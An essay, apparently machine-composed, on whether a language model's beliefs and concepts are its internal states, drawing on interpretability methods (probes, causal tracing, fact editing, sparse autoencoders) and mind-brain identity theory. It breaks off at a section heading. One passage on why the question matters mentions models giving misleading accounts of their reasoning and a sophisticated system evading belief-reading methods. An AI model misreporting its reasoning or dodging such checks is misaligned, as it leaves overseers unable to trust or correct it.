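# Whether the beliefs and concepts attributed to neural networks can be identified with their internal states

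## The question, and what there is inside a neural network

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", it continues with "Paris". People who work with such systems often say that the model believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Some also point to a place inside the model where they say the belief is located.

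The best-known attempt to find such a place is by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They searched GPT-family models for the computations that matter most to completions of this kind, then tried changing a small set of numbers there. In GPT-J, an openly available model, they used such a change to link the Eiffel Tower with Rome. Besides repeating the new sentence, the altered model produced completions that placed the tower in Rome when the prompt was about travelling from Berlin, and suggested places in Rome when the prompt was about what lay nearby. On their project page, Meng and colleagues ask whether one can "edit a model's belief in a specific fact" this way.

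On a modest reading, that phrase means that changing some numbers changed what the model does. A bolder reading is that those numbers, or the patterns they produce, *are* the belief, much as lightning is an electric discharge. This report examines the bolder reading and the similar claim about concepts, as when researchers find a pattern that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and call it the model's concept of the bridge.

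### Attitude, content and carrier

Philosophers use "believe" to mean taking something to be so. Belief is a propositional attitude, a mental state directed at something that can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A an attitude and P a proposition. For example, Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, and someone else may doubt or fear the same proposition.

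It helps to keep these parts separate when describing a network. The philosopher Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that the concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans", so knowing which concepts are active is not enough. Knowing the proposition is not enough either, because a system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or have one as its goal.

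The content of a belief is what it is about, here that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The carrier, which philosophers also call the "vehicle", is the internal state or structure that has this content. The carrier of a printed sentence about the tower is ink on paper, and a German sentence made of different letters can have the same content. In a network, the carrier would be some arrangement of numbers. The proposal is to identify the belief with the carrier or with the state of having it, and nobody proposes that the numbers are the content. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people sometimes use "the belief" to refer to a stored representation and sometimes to the condition of having it stored.

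The word "belief" is also ambiguous between a thought someone is having now and one they would have if something prompted it. Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous, though the thought seldom crosses his mind. When it does, he has the belief *occurrently*, and the rest of the time he has it only *dispositionally*. Most of what anyone believes at a given moment is dispositional, and people keep such beliefs while asleep.

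### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings information from other tokens into each token's vector. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention lets the vector for "it" pick up information from "class". In GPT-type models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The other part of the layer, a small feed-forward network known as an MLP, works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every token that might come next.

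Neither part of a layer overwrites the vector it works on. Each adds to it:

h′ = h + a + m

where h is the vector that enters the layer, a is what attention contributes, m is what the MLP contributes, and h′ goes on to the next layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It does no processing of its own. Every layer takes its input from it and adds its output to it, so whatever an early layer passes to a later one travels this way.

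The numbers in a neural network are of two sorts, weights and activations. Training fixes the weights, which then stay the same whatever the input. GPT-2 XL, one of the models that Meng and colleagues studied, has 1.5 billion of them. The activations are the numbers that the network computes while it processes a particular input, and they include the vectors in the residual stream. The network uses the same weights to process a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and a prompt about cheese, but it computes different activations for each.

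A vector of ten thousand numbers marks a point in a space of ten thousand dimensions. Many researchers expect the network to encode a feature along a direction in that space, rather than in a single number. One reason is that, as Elhage and colleagues observe, one could rotate the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that acts on it, without changing the model's behaviour. Each coordinate would then hold a different number, so there is no special reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. A network can also represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap a little, though this causes some interference between them.

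Chalmers suggests that occurrent attitudes would be in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights. If so, "the model's belief about the Eiffel Tower" could refer to at least two things inside the model: a pattern of activations that arises while it processes a prompt about the tower, and whatever in the weights produces that pattern. Activations alone cannot account for a belief that the model is supposed to have between prompts, when it is computing nothing. The weights persist, but the same weight matrix is also used for many other facts, and it takes further work to say which aspect of it concerns the tower.

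### Probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect some feature from a network's activations. To look for grammatical number, for example, they run the network on many sentences whose subjects are labeled singular or plural, record the activation vector h at one layer for each sentence, and fit a direction w such that w·h is high for plurals and low for singulars. If the probe still distinguishes plurals from singulars on sentences held back from training, the activations at that layer carry information about grammatical number.

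Finding information with a probe does not show that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. Probes are also limited in practice because someone must already know the right answers for the training examples.

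An intervention tests for use. The experimenter changes activations or weights and looks at what changes downstream. The crudest form is ablation, which switches off part of the network. Causal tracing, the method of Meng and colleagues, is finer and takes three runs. In the first the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" undisturbed, and the experimenter records all the activations. In the second the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for the tower's name, and the probability of "Paris" drops. The third run has the same noise, except that at one token and one layer the experimenter puts back the recorded, clean activation. The effect of that one state is the difference

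P(Paris, with the state restored) − P(Paris, with noise only).

Repeating this for each token and layer gives a map of which states matter. The map showed an unsurprising peak just before the output and another in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

The Rome edit changes the model's weights. Meng and colleagues treat one matrix in a middle-layer MLP as a store that returns a value when it receives a key. They compute the key, a vector that stands for the subject, and search for a value, an output vector that would make the model produce the new answer. They then alter the matrix so that it turns that key into that value while disturbing other stored pairs as little as possible. But Chalmers reports that the new link runs in only one direction, so "Rome has a tower called" does not produce "The Eiffel Tower", and Thibodeau (2022), in *But is it really in Rome?*, found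 the edit "a bit more finicky than one might initially think".

An intervention can show that a state affects the output, and how. It leaves open whether the state *represents* anything. On Millière and Buckner's account, a representation must be able to be wrong, which a mere link in a causal chain cannot be. Telling the two apart requires a theory of what the state is supposed to track, based for instance on what training selected it for, and probing and patching cannot supply that theory.

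Another difficulty is that probes find only what somebody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders address this. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to reproduce the model's activation vectors after passing them through a middle layer in which only a few units are active at any time. The largest one in a 2024 study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units, with only around a hundred active at once. Each unit corresponds to a direction in the original model's activations. Researchers, or another language model working for them, read the text that activates a unit and name the unit accordingly.

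The result is a list of candidate features that nobody had to specify beforehand, and some of them look like concepts. Their names need careful interpretation. Chalmers gives the example of a unit labelled "sycophancy", which is active when the model flatters. A model can flatter without having the concept of flattery, so the unit may mark a trait of the model's behaviour rather than a concept. Knowing which concepts are active is also not enough to identify which propositions the model represents, let alone its attitudes towards them.

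### What "the belief is an internal state" may claim

Suppose researchers had used these tools to find one internal state with every feature anyone could require of a belief about the Eiffel Tower. The sentence "The belief is that state" could still mean several different things.

The claim could be that "the model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" means the same as some description of activations or weights. One person who understands both expressions and can still sensibly wonder whether one is true when the other is would be enough to refute it. Defenders of mind–brain identity have generally not wanted this claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* recounts the arguments of the philosopher U. T. Place, who gave the example of a table that is an old packing case. "This table" and "this old packing case" differ in meaning but refer to the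 same piece of furniture. Hilary Putnam similarly distinguished sameness of meaning from empirical reduction, the discovery that two non-synonymous terms pick out one thing.

One can still hold that a kind of belief is a kind of internal state, even if the words for them are not synonyms. The terms "type" and "token" come from counting words. A telegram that reads "love and love and love" contains two word types and five word tokens. Type identity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it in its entry on functionalism, is the claim that every kind of mental state is identical to one kind of neural state. If "neural" is replaced with "internal", the claim also covers neural networks. It then implies that everything that believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris has the same kind of internal state, and that everything with that kind of state has the belief. A single believer without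 that kind of state would refute the claim. If the claim is restricted, say to networks of one design, only a counterexample from within that group would refute it.

Token identity is the much weaker claim that each belief of a model is some state of that model. The states of two models need not have anything in common, even when the models share a belief. Since a thing cannot differ from itself, the way to refute a particular token identity is to find something true of the belief but false of the state, such as that it lasted beyond a certain time.

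A further claim identifies the belief with a functional state, defined by its causes and effects. For the tower, this would include a tendency to produce the answer "Paris" and, in a system that wants to see the tower and can travel, a trip to France. On this view, "belief" is like the label "amplifier" on an electronics diagram, which can leave open whether the component is a valve or a transistor. The claim would be refuted if two systems had the same causal organisation but only one had the belief. Some philosophers, however, use functional descriptions only to find the underlying state, and then identify the belief with that state, which corresponds to the valve or transistor.

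The view opposed to all these is that no particular internal state corresponds to the belief. Some who hold it think that neither networks nor people have beliefs. Others think that beliefs exist, and that believing something means showing a certain pattern in what one does and would do, whatever produces the pattern. The opposing view would be false if a separate internal state came and went with this one belief, had the belief's causes and effects, and could be changed without changing other beliefs. Such a state would not quite refute the claim that the belief is the pattern, because someone who makes that claim could accept the state as the pattern's cause.

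### Why the answer matters

The question matters partly for practical reasons. Chalmers argues that AI safety requires knowing a system's goals and what it believes about the world. A model's written account of its own reasoning is often inaccurate. If its beliefs are internal states that researchers can locate, reading those states might reveal what it believes even when its output is misleading. Token identity would be enough for reading one model, but whether a method developed on one model would work on others depends on something closer to type identity. If belief is instead a pattern in behaviour, the activations can at most be evidence about it, though perhaps very good evidence. Chalmers does not think that reading beliefs would make AI safe, since a sophisticated system could find ways to evade detection.

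The other concern is whether talk of a network's beliefs is literally true. Millière and Buckner's survey describes views ranging from calling such talk a category error, to treating it as a useful fiction, to holding that people's everyday interactions with language models already justify it. The tools' findings alone don't settle the question. A model might literally have beliefs without a separate internal state for each, or it might have a distinct internal record of the Eiffel Tower's location that doesn't count as a belief because, as some hold, belief requires consciousness or a mind. Chalmers proposes to avoid the dispute over whether belief has these requirements by using "generalized propositional attitudes", a category broad enough to include a thermostat that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70.

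## Having the same meaning and being the same thing

People understood the word "believe" for centuries before anyone built a neural network, so nobody could work out from its meaning that a belief is a pattern of activations. Suppose a researcher singles out one such pattern, v. If an identity statement could be true only when it followed from the meanings of its words, "the model's belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is v" would be false whatever experiments showed.

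Putnam, in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), thought that analytic philosophers were reasoning about pain and the brain in much this way. He said they followed two rules, mostly without stating them. The first is that "being A is being B" can be correct only if it follows, in some sense, from the meanings of "A" and "B". The second is that such a statement can be philosophically informative only if it is in some sense reductive. For example, "being in pain is having a certain unpleasant sensation" is uninformative, while "being in pain is having a certain disposition to behave" would be informative if it were true. Putnam thought these rules were excellent for anyone who still believed in the 1930s programme of analysing disputed notions into more basic ones, but that for everyone else they made philosophy "a mug's game". A philosopher who obeys both rules must find statements that reduce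 pain to something else and also follow from what "pain" means, and such statements may not exist.

Putnam's solution was to distinguish concepts from properties. He uses "property" for anything that a predicate or a measure can naturally represent, such as being in pain, being in a certain brain state, or having a certain temperature. For formal purposes, he identifies a concept with a class of synonymous expressions, so the concept of temperature is the class containing "temperature" and every expression with the same meaning. He does not claim that concepts really are such classes, just as a logician can identify the number 2 with the class of all pairs without claiming that 2 really is that class.

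The philosopher Rudolf Carnap treated concepts and properties as the same. Putnam's counterexample is temperature. "Temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy" seems to be a true identity between properties, but "The concept of temperature is the same concept as the concept of mean molecular kinetic energy" is false. Physicists learned the identity by building and testing theories, and Putnam calls such a discovery an empirical reduction. His other examples are that water is H2O and that light is electromagnetic radiation.

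Putnam's concepts belong to a language, whereas interpretability researchers who speak of a model's concept of the Golden Gate Bridge mean something that the model has. In Putnam's terms, the researchers are proposing that having a concept of the bridge is the same property as having a certain direction in activation space.

### Knowing one without knowing the other

A common argument against identifying pain with a brain state starts from what a person in pain knows. Written out in full, it runs:

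1. I can know that I am in pain and have no idea that I am in brain state S.
2. If pain were brain state S, I could not know that I was in pain without knowing that I was in S.
3. So pain is not brain state S.

Putnam grants the first premise but applies the same reasoning to temperature. A person can know that a stove is hot without knowing that its mean molecular kinetic energy is high, or even that molecules exist. The same reasoning would imply that temperature is not mean molecular kinetic energy, which contradicts physics.

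The fault is in the second premise, which people who use the argument tend to leave unstated. What someone knows depends on how they think of a thing as well as on which thing it is. Someone can sit at Place's table without knowing that it is an old packing case. In the terminology of Putnam (1964), *Robots*, "knowing that" creates an intensional context, where replacing a term with another term for the same thing can turn a true sentence into a false one. The first premise implies only that the *concept* of pain is not the *concept* of being in brain state S.

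The argument carries over to a network with hardly a change:

1. I can know that the model believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris without knowing that it has activation pattern v.
2. If the belief were v, I could not know about the belief without knowing about v.
3. So the belief is not v.

The argument fails at the same step. A user learns about the model's belief, if it has one, from its answers without needing to have heard of vectors, much as a cook learns from the warmth on her hand that the stove is on without needing to have heard of molecules.

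Removing this objection gives no reason to think that the belief *is* v. It also doesn't answer the point that a belief lasting between prompts cannot be a pattern of activations, because that point doesn't depend on what anybody knows.

In *Robots*, Putnam imagines a community of robots who speak English, do experiments and know nothing about how they are built. A robot says "I see something that looks red" whenever a component called flip-flop 72 is on. It has no reasons for this report and needs none, but to say "flip-flop 72 is on" it needs evidence and a theory of how it works. After centuries of science, the robots discover the connection. Some robot philosophers hold that seeming to see red is the same state as having flip-flop 72 on. Others reply that the two expressions differ in meaning, so the states must be different.

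Putnam thinks this dispute would arise for any system that uses language, builds theories, starts out ignorant of its own make-up and later investigates it. The difference in meaning therefore cannot show that human minds contain something machines lack. Putnam did deny that the robot's two states were identical, but his reason was that robots built differently could share one psychology.

### What identity adds to a perfect correlation

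Suppose a probe for v never makes a mistake, so v is present exactly when the model has the belief. A cautious researcher might say only that v and the belief are perfectly correlated. Every prediction that follows from "the belief is v" seems to follow from the correlation too, so there seems to be no reason to add that they are identical.

Some philosophers had argued in this way about pains and brain states. Putnam answers that, by the same reasoning, light would only be correlated with electromagnetic radiation. Two theories can make the same predictions and still "open and exclude different questions". Anyone who says that light always accompanies the radiation has to explain what else light is and why the two occur together, but neither question arises if light *is* the radiation.

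Two distinct things can vary together. The height of the mercury in a thermometer rises and falls with the temperature of the room because mercury expands when heated. V and the belief may also be distinct things with some such link between them. An earlier layer might hold the information about the tower and produce v as a by-product, or v might mark sentences that people often assert, which usually coincide with the ones the model treats as true. In either case, the probe could score perfectly on every available test even though v was only correlated with the belief.

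Correlation is also a poor guide to new cases. Putnam, in *Brains and Behaviour*, imagines people who have trained themselves to suppress every sign of pain, including all talk about it. Suppose their brains show the characteristic electrical spike that accompanies pain in ordinary humans. A sceptic can still doubt that they are in pain, because the correlation was established only for ordinary humans and a spike could have almost any cause. Putnam then supposes that scientists detect waves that a simple scheme decodes into coherent English, and that in ordinary people the English matches what they are thinking. If the same scheme produces coherent English from the suppressors' brains, chance is no longer a serious explanation, and the waves very probably give their thoughts too.

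Putnam does not regard even this as final. He imagines another kind of wave, found only in these people, that decodes into gloating that they have fooled the investigators and feel no pain after all. Scientists would then have to reconsider. The parallel with probes is fairly close. A classifier that separates true sentences from false ones is like the spike. A method that used a simple rule to decode many different contents from a network, and whose results agreed with the network's later behavior, would provide much stronger evidence. Researchers might still have to revise their interpretation if they found something else in the activations.

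Putnam gives three methodological grounds on which it is reasonable to go beyond correlation and accept an identity, and he thinks they are much the same in all reductions. He was arguing that pain is a functional state and not a chemical state of the brain, but one can make the same demands of a proposal about v.

An identification should make it possible to derive the laws of the higher-level science from the lower-level description, as physicists can derive laws about the pressure and temperature of a gas from facts about its molecules. For belief, the laws would be rough generalisations, such as that a system that wants something tends to do what it believes will bring it about. Chalmers thinks this generalisation is plausibly part of what believing and wanting are. To derive it for a network, researchers would have to find v and also learn how v interacts with whatever carries the model's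 goals, and how the layers turn the two into an action.

The state should also explain the behaviour and not merely accompany it. On Putnam's account, ordinary people can judge that something is hot without measuring kinetic energy, but the kinetic energy has to explain the signs they judge by. People judge that someone believes the tower is in Paris by many signs, including whether the person answers differently worded questions correctly, draws the right conclusions, and sets off for the right city. So v would have to explain all or most of these, and interventions on v would have to alter them together. The edit that moved the tower to Rome altered several at once, which counts in favour of the stored association as an explanation. But the edit did not work in the reverse direction, from Rome to the tower, which counts against calling the association the whole of the belief.

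Putnam's remaining ground is that the identification gets rid of questions which "represent an altogether wrong way of looking at the matter". Taken alone, this is the weakest of the three, because someone who denies the identity will think the questions are good ones. It gains force only when the other two grounds have already made the questions look pointless. For v, that would mean that researchers had looked for something further that v might be a sign or by-product of, and had found no remaining role for it. If v also appeared whenever a model quoted a sentence without endorsing it, it would be reasonable to ask what belief requires besides v, and nobody should want to rule that question out.

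### Lewis's two steps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the theory that Putnam was arguing against to Place and Herbert Feigl in the 1950s. J. J. C. Smart soon became its best-known defender. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Theory*, Place and Smart at first applied it only to mental concepts that seemed hard to analyse in terms of behaviour, especially sensations. Belief was not a central case for them. According to *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*, Smart held that theories about the nature of the mind make no competing empirical predictions, so one should choose between them on grounds such as simplicity rather than by experiment.

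David Lewis thought this made the identification look too optional. If the words mean what he thinks they mean, a suitable scientific discovery would *entail* the identity. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, gives the argument in two steps and a conclusion:

Mental state M is whatever occupies causal role R. (This follows from what "M" means.)

What occupies causal role R is neural state N. (This is a finding of physiology.)

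Therefore M is N.

His illustration is a detective in the drawing room of a country house. The detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. His listeners have never heard the names "X", "Y" and "Z" before and know only what he has said about them. If they then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did all these things, and that no other three people did, they must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. These identities follow from what the listeners have learned, so nobody has to propose them for the sake of a simpler theory.

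In Lewis's notation the whole story is T[t], where t stands for the new names. Put variables in place of the names and the result is T[x], a description of a set of roles that someone or other might fill. The names then have the definition

t = the one and only x such that T[x].

For mental words, the story consists of platitudes everyone knows about how mental states, sensory stimuli and movements cause one another. Lewis requires only that most of these platitudes be true. The words name nothing if no candidate comes close to filling the roles, or if two candidates fill them equally well, because in that case neither is *the* occupant.

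To apply this to a network, one would write down the causal role of belief and look for whatever fills it. Lewis allows different things to fill the role in different species, or even in different people, so v could be the belief in one model and something else could be the belief in another. To avoid needing a separate definition for each of the countless things one can believe, he suggests treating belief as one state that relates people to propositions, as centigrade temperature relates objects to numbers. Nobody defines 20 degrees and 21 degrees separately. On this suggestion, a single pattern for the Eiffel Tower would be a small part of what researchers needed. They would have to find the general way in which the network's states match up with propositions, so that they could tell from the state which proposition the network believed.

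The argument is weak at the step that rests on meaning. Putnam had already objected, in *Robots*, that if "pain" were a term in a theory, then "I am in pain" would be a hypothesis, and it would make sense to say "I think that I have a severe pain, but I'm not sure". He thought that such words get part of their meaning from people's use of them to report their own states, and that a role in a theory cannot supply that part. Lewis agrees that nobody introduced mental words as theoretical terms. He calls the story that people did so a myth, but possibly a good one, if the words now mean what they would have meant had it been true. The claim that they do is a hypothesis about English, and he says he has not tested it.

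### Where the role comes from

Lewis's argument depends on what goes into role R. Lewis takes the role from common knowledge, but other philosophers take it from science, a position that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) calls psychofunctionalism. On that view, the best scientific explanation of human behaviour defines mental states, and the definitions can include features that only careful experiments could reveal. A scientific theory might distinguish depression from sadness by causes and effects that common sense cannot separate, and it might drop a familiar state such as buyer's regret for lack of evidence.

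Defining the role of belief from experimental psychology can lead to a different conclusion about a machine than defining it from common knowledge. Psychologists might discover that human beliefs fade when people don't use them, and fade faster under stress. If the role included this fading, a language model whose weights never change after training would have no state that filled it. The model could answer every question about Paris correctly, reason from its answers and plan a trip, and still have no beliefs, because it does not forget as people do. A role drawn from common knowledge would probably not include stress or rates of fading, so the model could still have states that fill it.

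Lewis's common-knowledge platitudes can also be demanding, because they connect mental states with sensory stimuli and motor responses, and a model that only receives and produces text has neither in the usual sense. The model is excluded if stimuli and responses require eyes and limbs, but not if a prompt counts as a stimulus and a printed word as a response. Lewis allows that a few platitudes may fail, which leaves some room for the second interpretation. The English meaning of "believe" does not obviously decide between the two.

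Chalmers considers whether belief might depend on undiscovered details of human cognition, in which case Martians who seemed to believe things might turn out not to. He thinks the ordinary word "belief" is less "chauvinistic" than this. The example is persuasive, because people would hardly stop saying that a talkative Martian had beliefs on learning that its memory decayed along a different curve from ours. But there is also a case for the science-based view. Common sense offers little guidance about systems that resemble people in conversation and differ from them in nearly everything else, and a role vague enough to include every system that converses like a person may not pick out a single kind of state.

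### Kripke's objection

The early identity theorists thought that "pain is C-fibre stimulation" was true only contingently, meaning it could have been false. (C-fibres are a type of nerve fibre, and philosophers use their stimulation as a stand-in for whatever brain state goes with pain.) Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, argued that a true identity of this kind could not have been false. His argument relies on *rigid designators*, terms that pick out the same thing in every possible situation in which they pick out anything. "Benjamin Franklin" is a rigid designator, but "the inventor of bifocals" is not, since somebody else might have invented them. Franklin might therefore not have been the inventor of bifocals, though he would still have been Franklin. When both terms are rigid, as Kripke thinks "heat" and "molecular motion" are, a true identity between them is necessary.

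This is compatible with Putnam's claim that people discover such identities by investigation. But it requires anyone who accepts an identity to explain why it *seems* that things could have turned out differently. Kripke has an explanation for heat. People pick heat out by the sensation it produces in them, and something other than molecular motion might have produced that sensation. When they seem to imagine heat without molecular motion, they are really imagining a situation in which they have the feeling of heat without heat. He argues that this explanation is not available for pain, because to have the feeling of pain is to have pain. So if C-fibre stimulation could occur without any feeling of pain, it could occur without pain, and the two are not identical.

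Soames (2015), in *Kripke on Mind-Body Identity*, replies that Kripke is wrong about heat. On Soames's view, we perceive heat directly, as he perceives his dog Lilly, rather than first noticing a sensation and then defining heat as its cause. He argues that an identity seems contingent simply because we need evidence to rule out that it is false, and that this holds for pain as much as for heat. Polák, in *Heat and Pain Identity Statements and the Imaginability Argument*, argues instead that if there can be unconscious pains, then pain, like heat, has a contingent property by which people pick it out.

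Kripke's argument is weaker when applied to belief, whether or not these replies succeed. People identify the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris by what it leads someone to say and do, not by how it feels, and they have it even while asleep. The belief and its appearances can therefore occur separately. Chalmers finds the gap between physical or computational facts and consciousness "much more pronounced" than the gap for propositional attitudes, and thinks there may be no gap for attitudes defined by their function. The argument would regain its force if belief turned out to require consciousness.

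But the necessity of identity also raises a problem for v that doesn't depend on feeling. If the belief is v, and both terms are rigid, then v could not exist anywhere without being that belief. Yet v is a list of numbers, and the same list could occur in a network with different weights, where later layers would use it for something about cheese. One can also rotate a model's whole residual stream without changing its behaviour, so the model could lose v and keep everything that makes people credit it with the belief.

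One response is to include the weights in the state, so that the belief is v together with whatever in this network produces and uses it. Another, from Lewis, is to treat "the belief" as a description like "the winner", which v happens to satisfy in this model but might not have satisfied in another. Kripke calls the corresponding view of pain "self-evidently absurd", because it implies that a particular pain could have existed without being a mental state. The view is much less absurd when applied to a list of numbers that carries a belief, since the same list might have carried something else or nothing.

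### Temperature outside gases

The standard example of an empirical reduction, that of temperature to average molecular kinetic energy, is also less simple than Putnam's use of it suggests. In an ordinary gas, the temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid near absolute zero, the vibrating atoms keep some kinetic energy that does not fall with the temperature. The thermal radiation inside an empty oven also has a temperature, but it contains no molecules.

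Physicists have a definition that covers all these cases:

1/T = ∂S/∂E

Here T is temperature, E is energy and S is entropy, which is roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with the system's overall condition. The formula relates temperature to how much the entropy changes when a little energy is added, with quantities such as volume held constant. It contains no term for what the system is made of.

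So temperature involves two identities, and both are real discoveries. Temperature *in a gas* is a matter of molecular motion, while temperature in general is something more abstract that gases, solids and radiation share. A claim about belief could take either form. Researchers might find that in GPT-J, or in transformers trained in a certain way, believing something is having a certain kind of internal state, without supposing that the same is true of people. Or they might find a more abstract property that all believers share, however they are built. A finding of the first kind would not establish a claim of the second.

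### Discovery or decision

All this assumes that there is a fact for researchers to find. Putnam doubts this in *Robots*. He asks whether Oscar, a robot described by the same psychological laws as a human being, is conscious. Putnam uses "conscious" broadly, to cover thoughts and attitudes as well as feelings, so the question includes belief.

Putnam finds the arguments on both sides poor. Some people say that when we laugh at a robot's joke we are enjoying the programmer's wit, but this overlooks robots that learn and make jokes no programmer thought of. Others object that someone could reprogram Oscar's character, but a sufficiently advanced surgeon might do the same to a human. The identity theory doesn't help Oscar's supporters either. Suppose that a human who sees red is in physical state P1 and that Oscar, in the corresponding situation, is in P2. One could identify seeing red with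 P1, in which case Oscar doesn't see red, or with "P1 or P2", in which case he does. Putnam complains that identity theorists don't help him choose.

Putnam concludes that whether such robots are conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". Until people decide whether to treat them as fellow members of our linguistic community, the statement that Oscar is conscious is neither true nor false. He would prefer to extend the concept of consciousness to robots, because discriminating between synthetic bodies by whether their parts are hard or soft seems to him as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

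By 1967 Putnam was proposing the empirical hypothesis that pain is a functional state. Anyone who accepts this hypothesis for what it explains should conclude that Oscar is in pain, because he has the same functional organisation as a human in pain. The choice is therefore less free than the word "decision" suggests, since there can be better and worse reasons for adopting a theory that settles it. Putnam also stipulates that Oscar's psychology matches ours, but whether a language model has states with anything like the causes and effects of beliefs has to be discovered, and much of that work must be done before only a decision remains.

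Chalmers thinks several notions are close to "belief", and he labels them belief1, belief2 and so on. A dispute over which of them is *really* belief is at least partly about words, but which systems have belief1 may still be a substantive question. He also expects researchers to do conceptual engineering, the deliberate design of better categories, and his generalised propositional attitudes are a step towards that. They include the thermostat's attitudes and also states that do not have the structure of a sentence, such as a mouse's map-like representation of places.

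A new criterion for belief need not change the subject, although it may seem to when someone asks whether a model believes what it says and is told that it has an attitude of a kind thermostats also have. Putnam's example of polio, in *Brains and Behaviour*, shows why. After doctors found the virus, they said that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. They had not given the word a new meaning, because "polio" had always meant something like the disease normally responsible for those symptoms, and they had found out which disease that was. If "belief" similarly means the state normally responsible for certain ways of speaking and acting, researchers could find that state in people or in networks and correct some everyday judgements while still talking about belief.

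Generalised attitudes do not have this defence, since Chalmers introduces them by stipulation, partly to avoid the question of whether AI systems have minds. The stipulation hardly matters for predicting what a model will do. It matters more for deciding whether a model lied, because lying is usually understood to require believing that one's answer is false. A thermostat with a faulty sensor represents the wrong temperature, but nobody thinks it is lying, or even mistaken in the way a person is. Chalmers leaves room for a separate project of finding out whether AI systems have genuine beliefs, using the same methods of looking inside them. Researchers who take it up will first have to say which of the several notions they are testing for.

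## The argument from multiple realisation

Putnam thought that the creatures that feel pain or hunger share no single kind of brain state, much as a gas and the radiation in an empty oven can have the same temperature despite being physically different. His argument persuaded most philosophers. Polger and Shapiro (2023), who criticize it, concede in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization* that the identity theory had almost no supporters by the mid-1970s.

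### Mammals and octopuses

Putnam starts from what someone who identifies pain with a brain state would have to find. It would be a physical-chemical state, since identity theorists never mentioned any other sort. The brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to be capable of it, and the brain of a creature that cannot feel pain would have to be incapable of it. It would also have to be a law of nature that any extraterrestrial in pain was in the same state. And because the theory covers every psychological state, one exception would refute it. Putnam suggests hunger:

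1. If hunger is a physical-chemical state of the brain, every hungry creature is in that state.
2. Mammals and octopuses both get hungry.
3. The physical-chemical state that goes with hunger in mammals differs from the one that goes with it in octopuses.
4. So hunger is not a physical-chemical state of the brain.

The argument is empirical. Putnam thinks it "overwhelmingly probable" that some psychological state will fit this pattern, but he admits he could be wrong. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, and have almost the same structure. Pain might likewise have evolved with the same chemistry everywhere, though Putnam calls that an ambitious hypothesis.

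A version about belief would replace hunger with the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and the two animals with a person and a language model. The third premise is then easy to accept, since a brain and a rack of computer chips have little chemistry in common. The second is harder to accept, because few people doubt that octopuses get hungry, but whether a model believes anything is in dispute. So the argument can show what follows if people and models share beliefs, but it gives no reason to think that they do.

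### A state of the whole organism

Putnam's alternative is that pain is a functional state, which he explains with a device from the theory of computation, the machine table. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, illustrates such tables with a vending machine. Suppose a Coke costs ten cents and the machine accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents):

| Input | If the machine is in S1 | If the machine is in S2 |
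|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Give nothing, go to S2 | Give a Coke, go to S1 |
| Dime | Give a Coke, stay in S1 | Give a Coke and a nickel, go to S1 |

S2 amounts to having received five cents towards the next Coke. S1 and S2 could be, for example, positions of a lever or charges in a circuit, provided that they are related to the coins, the drinks and each other as the table shows. Putnam calls such states "implicitly" specified.

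A probabilistic automaton has the same sort of table, but with probabilities attached to the transitions. A worn vending machine, for example, might go from S1 to S2 on nine nickels out of ten and otherwise stay in S1. Putnam allows the inputs to be sensory and the outputs to be movements. He defines a *Description* of a system as a true statement that the system has states that are related as some table specifies, and he calls that table the system's *functional organisation* relative to that Description.

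Putnam's hypothesis is that a creature capable of pain has a certain kind of functional organisation, and that it is in pain when it receives certain inputs. The organisation must include something like an order of preference and an ability to learn from experience. The inputs come from organs that normally signal damage, and the creature ranks them very low in its order of preference. A further clause excludes anything whose parts each have this kind of organisation, so a swarm of bees does not count as a single creature in pain. Putnam also remarks in passing that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some Description, which later caused problems for the theory.

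Putnam thinks this hypothesis is more likely than the brain-state theory because of how people recognise psychological states. People would not call an animal thirsty unless it sought out water and lost interest after drinking. Any two animals that pass this test have at least a roughly similar organisation, whereas similar behaviour is a much weaker reason to expect similar chemistry. Putnam also points out that the hypothesis does not require a brain, since a body together with a soul, if there are souls, could be a probabilistic automaton too.

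On this view, pain is a state of the whole organism. If belief is similar, the belief about the Eiffel Tower would be a state of the entire network, and a vector at one layer would at most be part of what puts the network in that state.

### Fodor's generalisation

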